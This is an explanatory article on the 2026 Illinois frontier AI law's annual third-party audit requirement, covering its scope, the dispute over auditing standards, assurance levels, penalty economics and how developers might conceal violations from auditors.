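Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It requires every large frontier developer to hire a third party to audit it each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. A large frontier developer is one that has trained a model above the state's compute threshold and, with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

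Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and employ or contract with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results.

The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Those restrictions could make it harder to repeat the audit work or keep evidence for a later dispute, so both sides should agree on them before the auditor draws a sample.

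The auditor's report must describe:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied", with any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations
- the developer's internal controls, in detail
- the audit's methods and the kind of information reviewed
- the people involved and any conflicts of interest

The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version as well. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The law doesn't specify what the auditor should write if the evidence is too weak to tell whether the developer complied.

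Law firms describe the scope of this audit differently. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the auditor assesses compliance with the whole Act. Cooley and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) say the same. DLA Piper calls the audits "third-party audits of artificial intelligence (AI) models", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says they examine model risks and mitigations. Akerman describes them as a check on whether developers follow their own policies.

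The enacted wording is "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. That section covers the developer's safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and false or misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in Section 15, which the audit does not cover, and no section requires a developer to disclose its compute total. Akerman's description is therefore closer than the others, though a little too narrow.

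An auditor could still check compute and incidents indirectly. A developer must publish a transparency report only for models above the compute threshold, so the auditor needs to know which models those are. The developer's framework must also explain how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must follow that framework. An auditor could test the process by, for example, checking how staff classified a random sample of alerts.

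The section on federal law lets developers comply with Illinois law by following a designated federal standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that such a standard must require audits at least as rigorous as the state's. The section also requires the federal audits to cover "critical safety incident reporting", so legislators may have believed that their own audit covered it too, although Section 10 doesn't say so.

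### The dispute over standards

Several technology trade associations opposed the audit. NetChoice (2026) told an Illinois House committee on 26 May that frontier model safety auditing had no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. "Companies cannot comply with auditing standards that do not yet exist," it wrote. A week later, it asked the governor to veto the bill or strike out the audit requirement.

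Ninia Linero, a representative of TechNet, made a similar objection at a Senate committee hearing on 20 May. She said that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Amendments that week had clarified who could do the audits and what the audits should include. OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favour of the bill.

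CCIA (2026), another trade association, proposed that Illinois first study whether qualified auditors and measurable standards exist, as Virginia has decided to do. The concern about auditor supply has some support. Latham & Watkins, which advises companies on the law, expects few candidates in the short term, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience.

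*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the objection weak because developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and the legal requirement may itself encourage people to develop standards. The center also points out that the audit is modest, since it tests whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether the model is safe.

NetChoice is right that there is no settled method for auditing frontier model safety. But ISAE 3000 already covers planning, evidence and reporting for many subjects. Brundage and colleagues also mention AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluators that covers issues including access and conflicts of interest. Some of NetChoice's other complaints don't apply to the enacted law, which has no "unreasonable" risk test or child safety provision.

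The larger difficulty is that an auditor needs a rule that a developer could break. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will review every serious alert within 24 hours. An auditor could check 59 serious alerts at random and, if all were reviewed on time, conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent were late. But no sample could show that a developer had breached a statement like "we may also solicit external expert input", which the NYU center quotes from one developer.

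### Four levels of assurance and internal audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a developer's safety and security. Their cost estimates are rough and date from January 2026.

| Level | Typical duration | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Any intentional concealment, undisclosed training | $300,000–$600,000 |
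| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Long-running concealment, undisclosed training, problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Compromised monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought that only the first could be achieved immediately, and that the third might be ready by early 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily.

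A random sample doesn't by itself raise an audit to a higher level. At AAL-2, the auditor can examine compute allocation records and samples of training logs, but assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. The model compute conclusion above needs more than that and is closer to AAL-3, at which the auditor has detailed compute accounting and can look for undisclosed training runs. The label "limited" can also mislead, because Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their first level wouldn't count as an audit under some standards elsewhere.

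An internal audit team, which works for the company but reports to its board, could supply some of the evidence more cheaply. Gomez and colleagues compare a team of employees, an outside contractor, and a mixed team under an internal chief auditor. They favour an internal chief who can bring in outside specialists, because the specialists add expertise and credibility while the most sensitive records stay with employees.

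They also suggest matching the frequency of audits to how quickly a subject changes. Yearly audits may be enough for governance, while software could monitor technical controls continuously. A short review of a new problem might take six to eight weeks. For sampling, the most useful step would be a monthly check that the developer is still hashing its records and keeping its logs, because an outside auditor who arrives a year later can't recover missing ones.

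Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit on its own too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance. Internal audit alone also wouldn't satisfy the Illinois law, which requires a third party. An outside auditor could use the internal team's work to plan the audit, but should draw the sample and examine the evidence independently.

Outside auditors have their own conflict of interest if they want the company to hire them again. Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the result but lets developers choose their auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and urge research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit. A regulator could, for instance, collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself.

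### Whether concealment pays

For a company that cares only about money, concealment pays unless

chance of detection × penalty > gain from concealment

"Detection" here has to mean that the regulator finds the violation, proves it and imposes the penalty. Illinois can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €300 million for a company with turnover of €10 billion. The table shows the chance of detection at which that company no longer profits from concealment, assuming the maximum fine and equal values for the dollar and the euro.

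| Gain from concealment | Illinois, first violation | Illinois, later violation | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 50% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 20 million | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough | 7% |
| 200 million | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough | 67% |
| 500 million | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

A gain of 20 million isn't much for a large developer. If a model earns 5 million a day, the developer would gain that much by avoiding a four-day delay.

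The chance of detection may also be much lower than the 95 percent in the sampling plan. With 79 draws and a check that exposes half of the false labels, the auditor has a 77 percent chance of finding at least one. If the regulator then has a 30 percent chance of proving a violation and winning the maximum fine, the overall chance of that fine is about 23 percent. The expected fine would be about €69 million in the EU and $230,000 in Illinois.

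Illinois's penalties have other gaps. Understating compute isn't itself a violation, so the attorney general would have to show that it led to one, such as a missing transparency report. The main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer that skipped its first audit would risk at most $1 million, about the price of an AAL-2 audit. For later violations, skipping the audit would probably cost more than complying.

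The maximum penalty for incidents also depends on how officials count violations. If a developer failed to report an attack by 700 agents and the state treated it as one violation, the limit would be $1 million. If the state counted each agent's part as a separate violation and applied the higher limit to every violation after the first, the total could reach about $2.1 billion.

In addition to any fine, a published audit report could damage a developer's reputation with customers and investors, and Cooley warns that the report's findings may become evidence in investigations or lawsuits. These consequences make concealment riskier, but they also give honest developers a reason to tell auditors as little as possible. A regulator could reduce that problem by setting much lower penalties for violations that a developer finds and reports itself.

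### Deliberate misreporting

Audit methods work best against honest error, because a clerk who mislabels a job by mistake isn't trying to evade the auditor's checks. Someone who hides a training run can study those checks first, forge the supporting records and persuade colleagues to give the same explanation. International auditing standards recognize that these tactics make auditors more likely to miss fraud than error. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect audits at their two lower levels to find some mistakes but be less likely to find fraud.

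Random selection still works against a dishonest developer, provided that the developer can't predict or influence the draw, but the check may detect a smaller share of false labels. A check that exposes 90 percent of accidental false labels might expose only 10 percent of those backed by forged evidence. With 79 draws, the risk of wrong acceptance would then rise from 6.7 percent to 74 percent. An auditor who measured the check's accuracy on ordinary mistakes would still report 6.7 percent.

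Employees can sometimes report what a developer has left out of its records. Illinois requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting process and protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report violations to the state. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to whistleblowers. If 50 people know about a hidden training run and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is about 64 percent. With five people, the chance is about 10 percent.

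If a developer would pay €300 million for a proven violation but only €5 million for losing the logs that would prove it, deleting the logs is cheaper. The penalty for unexplained gaps should therefore be close to the penalty for the violation they could hide, with an exception for a developer that can show the loss was accidental. The Illinois law sets no specific penalty for failing to keep computing logs.
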